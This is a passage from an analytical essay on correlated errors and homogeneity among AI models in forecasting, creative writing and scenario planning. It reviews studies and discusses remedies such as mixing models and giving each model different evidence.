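where 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7. If the standard deviation of the noise is 0.25, the correlation is 0.77, the same as Spiro's figure. (The same caution applies to the correlation of more than 0.9 between the growth forecast errors of the IMF and private economists.)

Spiro says that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, a range taken from earlier research. A fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions with the same information. If people's errors also correlated at about 0.77 in that test, the result for the models would be unremarkable.

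A more direct test would remove the luck. Researchers could subtract a good estimate of each event's probability from every model's forecast, then correlate the differences. In the example above, the differences would be only independent noise, so their correlation would be zero.

Spiro's averages allow a rough version of this test, with the Metaculus crowd's forecast as the good estimate. The variance of the models' errors was about 0.163, and the crowd's average squared error was 0.084. If the crowd's errors were entirely luck, and unrelated to how far the models differed from the crowd, the remaining correlation is

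(0.77 × 0.163 − 0.084) / (0.163 − 0.084) ≈ 0.5

So the models probably shared something besides luck, but it wasn't necessarily a bias. Spiro gave them only each question and some background, while the crowd could follow the news. If the models were just missing the same news, giving it to them might fix much of the problem.

### Whether AI has changed human forecasts

Spiro also looked for signs that people had begun to follow the models, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but this could be because new information moved the crowd towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved an extra 2.3% of the distance towards the models. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the effect could easily have been zero.

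The study was too small to be conclusive. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, the study would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro calculates that about 500 questions would be needed. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to follow the models, since the crowd's average squared error was about half the best model's. An official with no forecasting record and a deadline that afternoon might rely on a chatbot much more.

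A third test compared errors by topic. Before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models tended to overestimate the same kinds of event, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Spiro suggests that the models learned people's biases from their training data. Five topics are too few to be confident of this, but if it is right, chatbots may reinforce mistakes planners were already likely to make.

### Evidence from other models

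In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. This measure is less vulnerable to the problem of shared outcomes. Across 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

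More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the hope that competition between AI companies will produce variety. But random guessing is a weak baseline for judging that similarity, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who took the same tests separately would probably also share more wrong answers than chance predicts.

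Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm picked an AI model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of this gap is desirable, since competent firms should agree about applicants who cannot do the job.

Two studies of forecasting disagree somewhat about the value of using several models. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models predicted 104 football matches. Their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging all seven improved on the typical model's score by less than 1%. These correlations are between forecasts, not errors, and some correlation is expected because forecasters who know the sport should all favour the stronger team. Still, averaging helped so little that anyone who used all seven models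 would have learned little more than from one.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found more benefit from choosing unusual models. The researchers, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, tested five newer models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model specially trained in forecasting differed more. The best combination of five forecasts included two from the specially trained model and one each from Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

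Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but removing it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 0. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. Aitchison and colleagues picked the best team using the same questions they scored it on, so the gains would probably be smaller on new questions.

### Similar stories and scenarios

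Scenario writers also want ideas from AI, and probabilities do not measure how varied those ideas are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the results fell into two main groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. The paper presented such similarity as a long-term threat to human creativity.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, and the rest were spread across many rarer comparisons, such as a glacier, a pickpocket or a calligrapher.

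Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the original measure of similarity, which scores how close two answers are in wording and meaning. The 2025 paper had treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and 61% of pairs scored that high. But when Schaeffer and colleagues looked only at pairs with different ideas, 20–32% still scored above 0.8, partly because any two answers to the same request have a lot in common. Some excess similarity remains after this correction. Nobody knows how it compares with the similarity among human writers, who have also compared time to a river for thousands of years. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but did not use the answers because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

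There is little direct evidence about scenarios. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) compared human scenarios with ones that three old models wrote on subjects such as European ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050. Experts could not tell the two apart. GPT-3.5 used a narrow vocabulary and left many scenarios incomplete, yet the experts rated its scenarios as more human-like than the human ones. A minister who reads scenarios from five departments may therefore not notice that one model drafted them all. The study does not show whether scenarios drafted by one model for different departments would contain the same ideas.

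### What happens when AI models try to differ

An institution could ask a model for a future that nobody else will have considered. This works badly if every institution's model then suggests the same "unusual" future. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this ability with 16 models and 301 people. They asked for answers in 12 categories, such as a city, a flower or a disease. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner, and some had to differ from one. Partners gave the same answer this often:

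| | Any valid answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same AI model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

The models responded to the instructions, and often described the right strategy in their written reasoning, such as choosing something obscure. But two copies of the same model tended to choose the same obscure thing. Models varied widely. When told to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 made the same choice only 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time.

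Identical models struggle to give different answers partly because nothing distinguishes them. Choosing at random is a good solution, but AI models do it poorly. They did better when Ballestero and colleagues told them to write a long list of valid answers and then pick one at random. Making text generation more random also helped, but people were still better at giving different answers, and the models became worse at giving the same answer when they needed to.

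Similar AI advisers may help institutions that want their decisions to match, such as neighbouring states reopening their beaches. They are less useful when a government wants each department to explore a different risk.

### Evidence on remedies

Mixing models is the easiest remedy to try, but its benefits vary. It barely helped in the football study and helped more in Aitchison and colleagues' forecasts. Ballestero and colleagues found that two different models agreed less often than two copies of one model. But different models still agreed 36% of the time when they only had to give a valid answer, compared with 14% for people.

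Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated freight markets in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, with 50 AI agents hiring from a list of 20 companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, the GPT, Claude and Gemini agents in a given market all chose the same company most often, and it received up to 76% of requests. Mixing GPT, Claude and Gemini agents did not clearly spread the requests, and neither did shuffling the list. Telling the agents each company's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third.

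This suggests that institutions may diverge more easily if they know what others are doing. A government could publish a list of the futures its departments have already tested, so that the next department can ask an AI model for a different one. However, prices and capacity limits gave the freight agents a reason to diverge, while a department loses nothing by repeating a popular scenario.

Rewording the question can also make a model's answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, and all five increased variety in both wording and meaning. In the most successful versions, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. A planner who gets five stories that seem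 very different should therefore check whether they rest on different assumptions.

Asking the same model again helps with only some errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies several models that learn from the same data. If a model errs because of random choices during training, retraining it may correct the error. If each of five versions has an independent 20% chance of being wrong about some case, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if the data contain no examples of that kind of case, all five may be wrong, however often researchers retrain them.

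In that case, only more data can fix the problem. If 1% of cases are rare ones, a random sample of 100 will include none of them 37% of the time, and a sample of 500 will include none 0.7% of the time. Institutions could apply the same idea by giving each model different evidence, such as one region's hospital records or one industry's hiring figures. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, cites research in which AI forecasters with separate evidence avoided herding. It also reports that discussion improved forecasts among different models but not among copies of the same model.

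People could also write their own drafts before they consult AI, just as forecasters can record their estimates before they see a shared figure. Nobody appears to have tested this on scenarios, and it would not remove biases that people and AI models already share. Avoiding AI altogether could make forecasts less accurate. The same review cites an experiment in which AI assistance improved people's accuracy, even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident.

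A government could, at little expense, run the missing experiment on whether drafting scenarios before using AI preserves variety. It would ask 40 policy teams to write scenarios on the same subject, with a random half drafting their own before using AI and the other half starting with AI. Reviewers who did not know which teams had drafted first would list the main assumptions in each final scenario. If drafting first preserves variety, the 20 teams that did so should produce more distinct assumptions in total than the other 20, including some that no AI model suggested.
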